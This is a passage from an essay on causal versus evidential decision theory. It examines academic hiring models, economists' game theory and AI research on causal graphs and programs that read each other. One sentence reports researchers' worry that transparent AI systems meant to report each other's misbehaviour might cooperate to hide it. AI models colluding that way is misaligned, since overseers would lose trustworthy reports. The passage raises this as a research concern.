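Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four historical cases. In two of them, nobody had a good test. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, but it won few converts for almost a century. Astronomers could explain away awkward observations by adding more circles to the old system, until they saw the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus through Galileo's telescopes. In 1887 a Boston lawyer named Uriel Crocker argued that an economy could have the capacity to produce more than people were willing and able to buy. A Harvard professor called the idea absurd, and economists ignored it until the Great Depression.

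In the two medical cases, there was evidence against the standard treatment, but it had no bearing on who became a senior doctor. Pierre Louis found in the 1830s that pneumonia patients bled early died more often than those bled later, yet a leading textbook still recommended some bloodletting in 1909. In 1961 George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy saved no more lives than much smaller operations. In 1968 radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in the United States, and surgeons qualified partly by showing that they could perform it.

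These cases show that worse theories can last a long time when tests are weak or ignored, but they are much weaker evidence that homophily was the reason. Crocker was a lawyer and never came up for tenure, and astronomers without telescopes had respectable grounds for doubting that the Earth moves. In *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) also mention that bloodletting declined greatly during the nineteenth century because doctors adopted new theories of disease, not because of statistics. So a profession can largely give up a bad practice without improving how it tests its recruits.

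### Applying the model to decision theory

No experiment can decide between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), because both sides already expect one-boxers to leave richer if someone runs Newcomb's problem with a good predictor. A promotion panel has to go by the candidate's papers, and it is easier to see that a paper is careful and original than that its theory is right. David Lewis made a similar point about metaphysics. Stone (2018), in *Lewis and Cavell on ordinary language and academic philosophy*, quotes him as saying that two people who disagree about whether gods exist may both weigh every argument with care, without either making a "mistake of method". If that is also true of one-boxers and two-boxers, a panel that judges care and originality has little power to tell which side is right.

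The philosopher Hilary Kornblith would probably put it higher, since in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* he groups decision theory with logic and probability, as formal fields in which experts tend to converge as theory advances. But the proofs in decision theory mostly establish what follows from a rule, and rarely which rule to adopt. Joyce's representation theorem, for example, applies equally well to CDT and EDT. A panel can use mathematics to catch a bad argument for either theory, but that doesn't help it much in choosing between them.

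A bigger problem is that the model assumes one theory is better, which is the point in dispute. We would expect a two-boxing majority if CDT is the better theory and won, but also if it is the worse theory and homophily protected it. *Beetles* includes the case where the test doesn't distinguish between the camps. Their shares then stay constant without homophily, but with it, whichever camp starts with more than half takes over. The model therefore can't show whether CDT deserves its majority.

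CDT's early history also fits the model badly. In the early 1970s the best-known theory was Jeffrey's, and CDT had only a handful of supporters. If power was low and homophily strong, such a small camp should have died out. It may be fairer to count two-boxers instead of causal theorists, and that camp was not small, since Nozick's acquaintances split about evenly over the boxes. If causal theorists are the right group to count, either established philosophers must have changed their minds, or CDT must have been the better theory in a field with enough power to reward it. Akerlof and Michaillat leave such changes of mind out of their equations and take the number of early adherents as given.

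A theory can also win by supplying more research topics, if these let its supporters train more students. One extension of the model in *Beetles* has the camps train students at different rates. With the 50% and 48% chances of tenure from the example above, a worse theory would win without any homophily if its supporters each trained just over 4% more students. This may be relevant to CDT, because the long run of counterexamples and repairs has supplied many thesis topics. But many of those topics suit critics as well as defenders, so it isn't clear which camp gains more students from them.

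### Takeover or a lasting minority

In the basic model, one camp eventually disappears unless the camps' shares start exactly at the threshold. This can take an extremely long time, so the model could still be consistent with the sizeable one-boxing minority in decision theory today.

Suppose that neither theory does better in the test, that half of all candidates get tenure, and that a tenured career lasts 30 years. If each specialist trains two candidates over a career, the field stays about the same size, and r is 1/15 per year. Let t be the two-boxers' share. Solving the equation shows that

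(2t − 1)² / (t × (1 − t))

grows by a factor of e^(r × h × years). With homophily of 10%, one-boxers would need about 335 years to fall from 22% of specialists to 5%. Between the surveys of 2009 and 2020 they would have lost less than one percentage point. Samples of a few dozen people can't distinguish that from no change at all.

*Beetles* also has a version in which some students reject their supervisor's theory. Here the bias is a fixed number of percentage points instead of a proportion. If it is five points, and the test again can't tell the camps apart, the result depends heavily on how many students defect:

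| Defectors | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| One for every 50 students who follow their supervisor | A minority of about 10% |
| One for every 27 | A minority of about 22% |
| More than one for every 19 | An even split |

A lasting minority as large as the one-boxers is therefore possible, but a small change in the rate of defection could produce almost any other division. Nobody has measured that rate in decision theory, though it isn't zero. Gibbard, for example, wasn't persuaded by his supervisor's turn towards Kant.

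### How much homophily the majority would need

The same equation gives a rough idea of whether homophily could have created the two-boxing majority. Suppose that 60% of specialists were two-boxers in 1980 (only a guess) and 78% in 2020, and that nobody changed sides.

| Assumptions | Homophily needed | Two-boxing evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Field stays the same size | about 90% | 95% of two-boxers, 5% of one-boxers |
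| Field doubles in size | about 60% | 80% of two-boxers, 20% of one-boxers |
| Same size, but two-boxers start at 70% | about 33% | 66% of two-boxers, 34% of one-boxers |

The first two rows describe discrimination so severe that people would surely have noticed it. The third is less extreme, but it assumes that most of the majority already existed in 1980. Forty years is little more than one academic career, which is too short for the effects of a mild bias to build up. If the majority grew by anything like this much, most of the growth probably came from people changing their minds, or from students adopting a view their supervisors didn't hold.

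The model probably also overstates the effect of homophily in philosophy, because it draws evaluators from the candidate's own field. In philosophy, the whole department makes hiring decisions, and most of its members work on other subjects. Among philosophers in general who pick a side, only about 56% are two-boxers. If they made the decisions, homophily of 10% would give two-boxers a 50.6% chance of tenure and equally good one-boxers a 49.4% chance. Specialists have extra influence through their letters about candidates, so the real effect is likely to be somewhat larger.

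### Lewis's tacit treaty

Lewis, one of CDT's founders, thought that philosophers go out of their way to avoid this kind of favouritism. His *Academic appointments* (1989) begins with an argument that they ought to practise it. Universities exist to advance knowledge, and nobody can know something false. Academics with false views pass them on to students and build on them in research. So when members of a department choose a colleague, they should favour candidates whose views are true, as far as they can judge. Materialists, who think the mind is wholly physical, should tend to vote for materialists, and dualists for dualists.

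In years of meetings in two philosophy departments, and in the hundreds of letters he read from candidates' referees, however, Lewis saw nobody argue against an appointment on the ground that the candidate's conclusions were false. People would call a candidate's work shallow or undisciplined. If they mentioned disagreeing with a candidate's views at all, they made clear that their disagreement wasn't supposed to count, with remarks like "I hate his views myself, but still".

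Lewis considered several reasons for this restraint that both sides could accept. The voters might be wrong. A seventh materialist may contribute less than a second dualist, even if dualism is probably false. A candidate might change her mind, be right about other questions, or keep the majority alert. Lewis thought these reasons sometimes outweigh the advantage of being right, but that they don't explain why departments give that advantage no weight.

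He also rejected the idea that philosophers don't really believe their theories. His example was a philosopher trapped in a burning building, with some hope of an ordinary rescue, who is offered immediate escape through a machine that takes his body apart and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Whether the philosopher accepts may well depend on whether he thinks the copy would be him. He would be risking his life on his theory of personal identity, yet at the next day's department meeting he would refuse to base an appointment on it.

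Lewis's own explanation is a tacit treaty. A materialist would most like materialism to win, would next prefer the present mixture of views, and would least like dualism to win. A dualist has the reverse ranking. Since nobody can foresee who will have the votes in future, both camps may prefer to settle for the mixture. Each keeps to the treaty because there will always be another appointment. A separate treaty for every dispute would be unworkable, so a single one covers all views, including those too weak to threaten anyone. Lewis admits that the treaty "prolongs stalemate", but thinks it may be worth having anyway.

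Kornblith suspects that the treaty is a minor factor. He thinks philosophers are dimly aware that their opinions on disputed questions are poorly supported, and that this both explains and justifies their restraint. The burning building example doesn't refute him, because the trapped philosopher has to act on his best guess. Turning down a colleague for disagreeing with you requires a stronger justification than that.

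The difference matters most when one side seems to be winning. Lewis says a camp won't want the treaty if it expects to win soon. On Kornblith's account, restraint should weaken wherever people have good reason to trust expert opinion, and he thinks decision theory is such a field. Both explanations therefore suggest that one-boxers may get less protection than dualists, although Lewis's general treaty would still cover them. Lewis also left mathematics out of his explanation, because mathematicians agree about what is true. A specialist who considers one-boxing a plain mistake could treat it as a sign of poor work, as a mathematician treats a faulty proof.

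Lewis's evidence is about what people say, which may not match how they vote. Someone who never argues that a candidate is wrong may still find her paper shallow because they reject its conclusion. In *Beetles*, Akerlof and Michaillat cite the sociologist Michèle Lamont, who suggests that academics favour their own school of thought at every stage from graduate admissions to tenure. Lamont and Lewis could both be right if the treaty prevents open favouritism but not favouritism that people don't notice in themselves.

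A direct test would compare the tenure rates of one-boxers and two-boxers with equally good records. If specialists made the decisions and homophily were 10%, the rates would differ by less than six percentage points. A study would need about 1,250 candidates from each camp to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and the 2020 survey reached only 48 specialists in total.

### Promotion without homophily

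If Lewis is right and homophily is close to zero, a worse theory can no longer win just because it started with more supporters. But low power still makes progress very slow. With the turnover assumed above, a better theory would take about 1,650 years to grow from a quarter of the field to three quarters if the gap between P and a is two points, and about 110 years if the gap is 30 points.

If both camps do equally well on the test, their shares never change. So a majority can last without anyone favouring it, as long as students keep adopting their supervisors' views. The two-boxing majority could have arisen from good arguments, or partly by chance, and fair promotion would preserve it either way. Lewis's treaty would protect one-boxers from exclusion but wouldn't increase their share.

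### Zollman's model of shared results

A field may also settle on a theory too early because everyone reacts to the same evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this in models published in 2007 and 2010, which leave out careers and focus on who sees whose results. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods with unknown success rates. She uses whichever looks better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

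Suppose a researcher thinks that method A works 75% of the time and method B 25%. She is right about A, but B really works 80% of the time. She will keep using A, get the results she expects, and never learn that B is better. If everyone sees everyone's results, an early run of bad luck with B can leave the whole field with the same mistaken belief. In Zollman's simulations, groups found the better method more often when each member saw only a few colleagues' results, because someone was more likely to keep trying B. Stubborn initial beliefs also helped, but groups that combined stubbornness with little contact often failed to agree. The ideal is "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both methods properly and then ends.

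*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the advantage of limited contact in Zollman's original results doesn't hold when the success rates or the size of the network changes.

CDT's founders were few and in close touch, like the groups in the simulations that sometimes settled on a theory too soon. If other specialists had dropped EDT once they saw the medical counterexamples, nobody would have discovered how well it could be defended against them. But Eells and Jeffrey worked on answers in the 1980s, and Ahmed has defended evidential reasoning more recently, so the field has kept exploring both theories for half a century.

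The scientists in Zollman's model can also see whether a method has worked, but decision theorists have no agreed way to tell. If success means winning money in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing works better, but two-boxers deny that the winnings show who chose rationally. If success means producing publishable papers, the model may help explain which theory philosophers choose to work on, but a theory can lead to many papers without being true.

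## How economics treats the dispute

Economists hire, publish and train students largely apart from philosophers, which makes them a useful comparison. Most of them never have to choose between causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT), because their standard tools give CDT's answers without any mention of the theory. Philosophers' hiring practices can't explain this, because John Nash published his account of equilibrium in 1951 and Leonard Savage his theory of rational choice in 1954, well before Nozick's article started the dispute in 1969.

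### What the standard tools hold fixed

In Savage's theory, exactly one of several possible states of the world is actual, and an act is a list of consequences, one for each state. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = sum over s of P(s) × u(A(s))

where A(s) is the consequence of A in state s. The economist Robert Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, explains that Savage designed the theory for problems in which events are independent of the available acts. P(s) is therefore the same for every act. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million isn't there", the formula favours two-boxing, as CDT does.

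But the formula doesn't require us to describe the states that way. We could use these instead:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever act you choose, whether the prediction is right is also probabilistically independent of your act. Savage's formula then gives the same values as EDT, so it favours taking one box. To rule out describing the states this way, we have to add the condition that your act doesn't influence which state is actual. This description fails that condition because, once the prediction has been made, your choice influences whether it is right. Economists rarely need to state the condition, because the choices they study usually neither influence the relevant states nor provide evidence about them, as when an investor's returns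 depend on next month's weather.

Game theory extends Savage's approach to choices made against opponents. Sugden lists among its standard assumptions that each player maximises expected utility and treats the other's possible strategies as events in Savage's sense. By dominance, such a player never uses a strategy if another would do better whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. To check for one, we change each player's strategy in turn while holding the others' fixed. The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, states the conditional behind this test: if a player had picked a different strategy, the other players would still have picked theirs. Causal theorists rely on the same kind of conditional.

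Sugden considers it a "fundamental error" to treat a rational opponent like the weather. In one of his examples, A can end the game at once, leaving both players with nothing, or pay £1 so that B gets £10. B can then stop, or pay £1 so that A gets £10. If both pay and A then stops, each is £9 ahead. A could instead pay another £1 to give B £10 more, but a selfish A would refuse. Knowing this, B would stop at her turn, so A should stop immediately. But that conclusion depends on what B would do if A continued, and B cannot explain a move that she knows a rational player wouldn't make. So economists had their own trouble with counterfactual choices. Sugden responded by questioning the assumption that players know each other to be perfectly rational, which is different from adopting EDT.

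### Playing against a copy of yourself

The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, uses a simple prisoner's dilemma in which two players each either give the other $2 from a pot or take $1 for themselves. These are your winnings:

| | Other player gives | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| You give | $2 | $0 |
| You take | $3 | $1 |

Taking is $1 better in both columns, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to take, although both would do better if both gave.

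Now suppose the other player is a copy of you, facing the same choice, and that you expect the copy to match you with probability q. Under EDT,

- giving is worth 2q
- taking is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

so you should give if q is above 75%. With an exact copy that is certain to match you, giving is worth $2 and taking $1. Under CDT, you use a single credence p that the copy gives. Giving is then worth 2p and taking 1 + 2p, so you should take, even though you expect the copy to take as well. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends giving, because you and the copy run the same decision procedure.

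Most games don't require this choice. A stranger's decision is usually only weakly correlated with yours, and when q is below 75%, EDT also recommends taking. An economist can therefore spend a career on markets and auctions without encountering a case in which the theories clearly disagree.

### Binmore's case against the twins argument

Binmore rejects the argument that two rational players in the same position must choose alike and should therefore both give. He calls it the "fallacy of the twins". He accepts that giving would be right if the players had to act alike, but says that the game would then have only one player and wouldn't be the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose independently. If taking is the rational choice, a rational Bob will take, so Alice can't assume that he would give if she did. Binmore makes the same objection when the players are only likely to choose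 alike, because any correlation means they aren't choosing independently.

He applies this to voting too. He calculates that even in a very close race, one extra vote might decide the result once in 8,000 years. Some people reply that you should also count the votes of everyone who thinks like you, but Binmore points out that these people will still vote if you stay at home. The political scientist Robert Grafstein took the other side in *An Evidential Decision Theory of Turnout* (1991).

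In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), Binmore calls the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma "trivial" and asks why some scholars feel a deep need to deny the obvious. His best argument is that the payoffs record what Alice would do if she knew Bob's choice, and she would take whether he was giving or taking. He concludes that she should take, since she doesn't need to know what Bob is doing.

An evidentialist can agree about what Alice would do if she knew Bob's choice, whichever it was, just as EDT recommends taking both boxes when you can see into them. The evidentialist rejects the last step, from what Alice would do if she knew Bob's choice to what she should do when she doesn't. That step is safe if Bob's choice is independent of hers in every sense. CDT and EDT disagree about whether it is valid when his choice is causally independent of hers but correlated with it. Binmore can define the prisoner's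 dilemma so that it excludes copies, but someone facing a copy of themselves still has to choose.

Other economists have been more sympathetic. Peter Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates Newcomb's problem as a bet in which you get whatever is in the opaque box and may also stake the visible $1,000 on the million being there. The predictor has foreseen whether you will bet. Hammond finds the bet "quite tempting", and he agrees that two programs should cooperate if they can verify that they are identical. But he describes evidential reasoning as "rational folly", a useful mistake that standard game theory excludes.

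Hammond asks how much cooperation this folly could support in a large group where some people reason evidentially and the rest always take. If we extend Binmore's payoffs to such a group, an evidential reasoner who gives can expect at most $2 times the share of evidential reasoners. If she thinks nobody will give unless she does, she can expect $1 from taking. So giving would look better to her only if more than half the group reasoned evidentially.

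### Inflation and public expectations

The closest economic parallel to Newcomb's problem involves rational expectations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* describes this as the assumption that people consider all available information about the consequences of their decisions and tend not to repeat mistakes. If that information includes how governments behave, the public acts as the predictor. In *Rational expectations of government policy*, Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) presented the subject as an application of Newcomb's problem. In *An economic Newcomb problem*, John Broome (1989) called the theory "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem".

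A simple example shows why. Workers and firms agree on wages according to the inflation they expect, and the government then chooses inflation of 0% or 5%. Suppose the government gains two points for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected, because it raises employment, and loses two for each percentage point below. It also loses one point for each percentage point of inflation, whether expected or not.

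| | Public expected 0% | Public expected 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0% | 0 | −10 |
| Government chooses 5% | 5 | −5 |

Once wages are fixed, 5% is better by five points in either column, so CDT recommends it. But if the public forecasts correctly, a government that chooses 5% gets −5 and one that chooses 0% gets 0. If we treat the choice as evidence about the forecast, EDT recommends 0% whenever the forecast is more than 75% reliable, the same threshold as in the game against a copy.

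"Perfect example" may be too strong, though. Eells's defence of two-boxing applies here, perhaps better than it does to Newcomb's mysterious predictor. If the government already knows everything about itself that the public based its forecast on, its final choice gives it no further evidence about that forecast, so EDT also recommends 5%. Real governments also face the same choice every year, which gives them a causal reason to protect their reputation.

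Economists noticed that it is hard to advise a policymaker whose choices are predictable. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Herschel Grossman (1984) quotes Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace's worry that if the public also foresees changes of policy, this seems to end policy advice by "ruling out freedom for the policymaker".

Grossman's own example is the cost of studying engineering. Suppose a one-off rise of $1,000 would mean 300 fewer graduates, partly because some students would wait for the cost to fall. If the cost had always been $1,000 higher and everyone expected it to stay there, students would have no reason to wait, and there might be only 100 fewer graduates. The first comparison holds expectations fixed, while the second lets them match the policy. CDT and EDT differ in a similar way when they compare acts, but Grossman used the distinction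 to improve economists' models of policy and forecasts, not to propose a new theory of rational choice.

### Changing the game instead of the theory

Economists usually deal with the inflation problem by giving the government an earlier move. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained that a government can choose the best policy at each point given the current situation and still get a worse result than it could have had. Economists call this time inconsistency. In the example, a government free to decide later chooses 5% inflation, the public expects that, and the result is −5. If the government can bind itself to 0% before people agree on wages, the result is 0.

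CDT recommends that a government bind itself in advance because doing so causes the public to expect low inflation. The same reasoning applies to patents, another of Kydland and Prescott's cases. Once an invention exists, a government may be tempted to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who foresee this will invest less, so it is better to guarantee protection beforehand. A binding rule changes the government's options but not how a rational government chooses among them. Peter Ireland (1998), in *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, instead considers different assumptions about the public's expectations that would let a central bank build credibility, also without changing the theory of choice.

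Binmore makes the same reply to people who claim that others can read their intentions. Suppose each player could visibly commit to giving only if the other had made the same commitment. A player who committed would get $2 if the other did too and $1 otherwise, while a player who refused would always get $1. Committing is therefore sensible, but Binmore says this shows what is rational in a game with visible commitments, not in the prisoner's dilemma. He also doubts that people can commit this firmly or read each other this well.

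Cases in which you can't bind yourself are harder. Sugden discusses one from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight on Monday, you intend to drink a toxin on Tuesday that would make you ill for a day. Highly reliable lie detectors will check your intention, and you will keep the money even if you don't drink. You know on Monday that by Tuesday you will have no reason to drink, so if you are rational in the usual sense, you can't form the intention. Someone who sticks to her plans can form it and get the money.

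David Gauthier and Edward McClennen concluded that sticking to a good plan can be rational, so they changed the theory rather than the game. Sugden considers the result a stalemate. Someone who judges ways of choosing only by their results can see that sticking to plans brings better results, but on Tuesday the same standard gives her a reason not to drink the toxin. Sugden mentions Newcomb's problem in a footnote to his survey, where he calls it more fantastic than the toxin puzzle and says it has "less obvious relationship to economics". The toxin puzzle at least resembles familiar business problems, such as whether a firm can credibly threaten a price war that it wouldn't want to fight.

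### Theories that let choices move together

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed "superrationality". He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetric game, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only two outcomes: both players give or both take. Both do better if both give, so Hofstadter concluded that giving is the rational choice. Binmore would also call this the twins fallacy, because Hofstadter treats the correct answer as something the players can pick for its results.

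Fourny extends superrationality to games in which the players have different options or payoffs. His players are rational and correctly predict each other in every possible world, including worlds in which they choose differently. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give a player less than she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking guarantees at least $1, which eliminates the outcomes in which one player gets nothing. Giving then guarantees $2, which eliminates the outcome in which both take and leaves only the one in which both give. In an asymmetric game from Fourny's paper, the Nash equilibrium gives the players 5 and 6, while his method gives them 6 and 8. Some games have no such solution, but when one exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

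The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, whom Fourny counts among those who question Nash's assumption, study "translucent" players. Such a player thinks that if she changed her mind, others might notice and respond. Suppose you and your opponent both plan to give, but if you switched to taking, he would with probability t detect it and take too. Giving is worth $2 and switching is worth an average of $(3 − 2t), so you should give if t is above 50%. CDT gives the same answer, because your change of mind would cause his. Translucent players therefore challenge the usual assumptions of game theory but not CDT.

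Sugden suggests a different way out, which is that advice could be addressed to the players as a team. If two people each press a red or a white button, and win £10 each for both pressing red and £100 each for both pressing white, they should obviously press white. Yet this can't be proved from standard theory, because each person's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. Advice to the pair as a team would solve this game easily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team advice would be for both players to cooperate, and Sugden admits that this "threatens to subvert game theory".

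### Why most economists don't take sides

The PhilPapers surveys covered philosophers, so they don't show how economists would choose in Newcomb's problem. Economists' use of Nash equilibrium doesn't show this either, since an economist can find it a good model of markets and still take one box.

The simplest explanation for economists' relative silence is that many of them are asking a different question. Sugden says his discussion will be of no interest to economists who want only to predict behaviour. Binmore does argue about what is rational, but in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) he defends Nash equilibrium largely by pointing to its success in experiments. Slightly more than half of subjects cooperate when they first play the prisoner's dilemma, while about 90% contribute nothing in similar games once they have experience. This is good evidence about how people learn to treat strangers,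 but it has little bearing on cases involving copies or reliable predictors. Trial and error might even favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since people who took one box would keep finding a million dollars in it. But reputation would also matter in repeated play, so this wouldn't test the original problem.

Some economists may also think the problem is badly posed. A game theorist wants to know who moves first and what each player can observe. The best choice is one box if the predictor fills it after seeing your choice, and both boxes if the predictor fills it first and can't see your choice. Anyone who thinks these are the only possibilities will see no paradox. But the original problem fits the second description and adds that the prediction is reliable, and a correlation between prediction and choice doesn't make the problem inconsistent. Neal's proposed scenarios, in which the predictor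 relies on ordinary statistical patterns, suggest that a version with at least a moderately accurate predictor could really happen.

Career incentives probably matter too, though they explain which topics economists study better than which decision theory they favor. Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel prize in economics partly for their work on time inconsistency, which had obvious uses for central banks. A new argument about Newcomb's problem has no such use. But an economist who used evidential reasoning to explain why people vote or cooperate would also have something to publish. There is no good evidence that economists avoid EDT because it would harm their careers.

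Economics therefore gives CDT some independent support, but not much. Economists found it natural to hold other people's choices fixed without being prompted by causal decision theorists. But they adopted this assumption for games in which the choice between causal and evidential reasoning usually makes little difference, so its success there is weak evidence about cases where that choice matters.

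## How AI research treats the dispute

People can copy and read computer programs, so cases about copies and reliable predictors are more useful to AI researchers than to economists. Researchers who study causal inference usually treat an act as an intervention from outside, which leads to CDT's answers. Those who study interacting programs usually ask which program someone should build, and judge each program by its results. This tends to favour one-boxing when a predictor can read the program.

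### Pearl's interventions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics that researchers now use to reason about causes. He distinguishes P(y|x), the probability of y when we observe x, from P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when someone sets x from outside. In a causal graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, do(x) removes every arrow into x. An act modeled this way gives no information about what would normally have caused it.

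The example in Pearl's *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will* has 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks helpful overall but harmful for each sex because most of the people who took it were men, who recover more often anyway. Half the patients are men, so we should expect 40% to recover if everyone took the drug (the average of 60% for men and 20% for women), and 50% if nobody did. P(recovery|drug), the recovery rate among those who took the drug, is 50%, while P(recovery|do(drug)), the rate if everyone took it, is 40%. A health service deciding whether to use the drug should go by the 40%.

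Pearl draws a general lesson from cases like this in his textbook *Causality*. In a passage quoted by Poellinger, he blames Newcomb's problem on a confusion between actions, which are interventions, and acts, which are ordinary events that can serve as evidence. He calls evidential decision theory (EDT) a "bizarre theory" and traces it to Jeffrey's book. In a footnote, he says he avoids the name "causal decision theory" so as not to suggest that any noncausal theory could guide decisions. Pearl (2021) later wrote in *Causation and Decision Theory* that causal inference research "has settled this debate".

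Pearl's mathematics has settled how to calculate the effects of an intervention, but evidentialists can accept that. A doctor who prescribes the drug to all her patients learns nothing about their sex from her prescriptions, so her conditional probabilities already agree with Pearl's. Evidentialists can give the same reply to his other examples, such as avoiding the doctor to seem healthy or tampering with a barometer to prevent a storm. Someone who has just moved the needle herself won't take it as a sign of good weather. Newcomb's problem is harder because your choice remains good evidence about the prediction even after you account for everything else you know. Pearl's mathematics doesn't show that you should ignore that evidence.

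Perhaps some of Pearl's followers don't believe that the evidence is good. A LessWrong post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, suggests a test. Suppose you have asked for both boxes but haven't opened them yet. If you would bet that the million is there only at odds that suit a 1% chance, you accept the predictor's record and disagree with EDT only about how to choose. If you would accept worse odds, you doubt that the record applies to you, so you disagree about the facts. According to Schwarz, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour held that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula, and that the two camps really disagree about whether acts are interventions. If your choice is like taking a pill because an experimenter pays you to, it isn't evidence about you, and Jeffrey's formula then gives the same answer as CDT.

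Many AI students learn the causal approach without meeting a rival. In a course at the University of Edinburgh, Gutmann (2025) teaches them to model actions as interventions, and Manning's *Causal decisions and reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, calls decision-making "fundamentally a causal problem". MacDermott and colleagues point out that decision networks, also called influence diagrams, assign no probabilities to decisions. These diagrams therefore avoid the dispute, since a student who uses them never has to ask what her own decision is evidence of. Such teaching could entrench CDT's approach among AI researchers, though causal methods also have a good record of predicting what treatments and policies will do. We can infer little from that record about cases where a predictor foresees the decision itself.

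### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, asked what happens if the players in a game submit computer programs that can read each other. Take Binmore's prisoner's dilemma again ($2 each if both give, $1 each if both take, $3 and nothing if only one takes). Suppose both submit this program:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, give.
- Otherwise, take.

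Each program finds an exact match, so both give and each player gets $2. A player who submits anything else will face a program that takes, and will get at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem that programs can sustain any outcome players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could limit her to. In Binmore's game that minimum is $1. Programs could therefore sustain mutual taking, or an arrangement in which one player always gives and the other gives half the time, for average winnings of $1 and $2.50. So the theorem shows that programs can cooperate, but not that good programs will cooperate or share fairly.

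All of this is consistent with CDT. Your program causally affects whether the other one gives or takes, so CDT recommends submitting the matching program if you expect the other player to submit it too. Binmore could also accept this, by treating it as another game with visible commitments.

Cooperation that depends on matching text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other take. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof about the other program's behaviour. One of these, DupocBot, gives only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will give. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they may search far enough, even though each seems to need the other's cooperation before it can prove anything. We can prove that if a short enough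 proof of cooperation exists, both copies will find it and cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that such a proof exists.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved results about DupocBot in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other, and found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that more transparency allowed more cooperation. They see this as a possible danger, because AI systems that should report each other's misbehaviour might cooperate to hide it.

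This literature isn't fully independent of the one-boxing community on LessWrong. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), an early paper on proof-based programs, came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and LessWrong readers appear in its acknowledgements for their comments. We therefore shouldn't count AI researchers' interest in cooperating programs as wholly separate support for one-boxing, though these ties are no reason to doubt the theorems.

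### Which program to build

MacDermott and colleagues add a node for the agent's decision rule to the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, with arrows leading to both the decision and the prediction. Write U for the payoff, D for the decision and R for the rule. With nothing to observe before choosing, the theories then maximise different expectations:

- EDT: E[U | D = d]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]
- Functional decision theory (FDT), on their interpretation: E[U | do(R = r)]

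They also explain what data EDT and CDT need. EDT needs only records of what similar agents chose and received. CDT needs a randomised trial that assigns choices in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For someone building a program, we can add a trial that assigns the rule before the predictor examines it. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and responds to the rule, and half of the participants would take one box if left alone.

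| How you collect the data | Average from one box | Average from both |
|---|---|---|
| Watch what people choose | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assign choices after the predictor has filled the boxes | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Assign rules before the predictor examines them | $990,000 | $11,000 |

CDT also recommends building a program that one-boxes, because the rule you install causes the prediction. But once the predictor has filled the boxes, CDT still recommends taking both.

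The builder's standard of judging programs by their results doesn't always agree with EDT either. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) discusses a variant of the medical cases in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, so EDT recommends against petting a kitten. People assigned a rule of petting kittens would be no more likely to have the parasite and would enjoy themselves more. The builder's standard therefore favours CDT's answer in this case, although it favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

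Some philosophers have used similar graphs to defend one-boxing as a choice. Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer for many years. According to Poellinger, he then added a node for the agent's decision situation, including her beliefs and principles, as a common cause of the prediction and the act. Spohn concluded that causal decision theorists should take one box. Most of them would reply that the agent controls only the act. Pearl's rules determine what follows from an intervention on any node, but not which node the agent controls.

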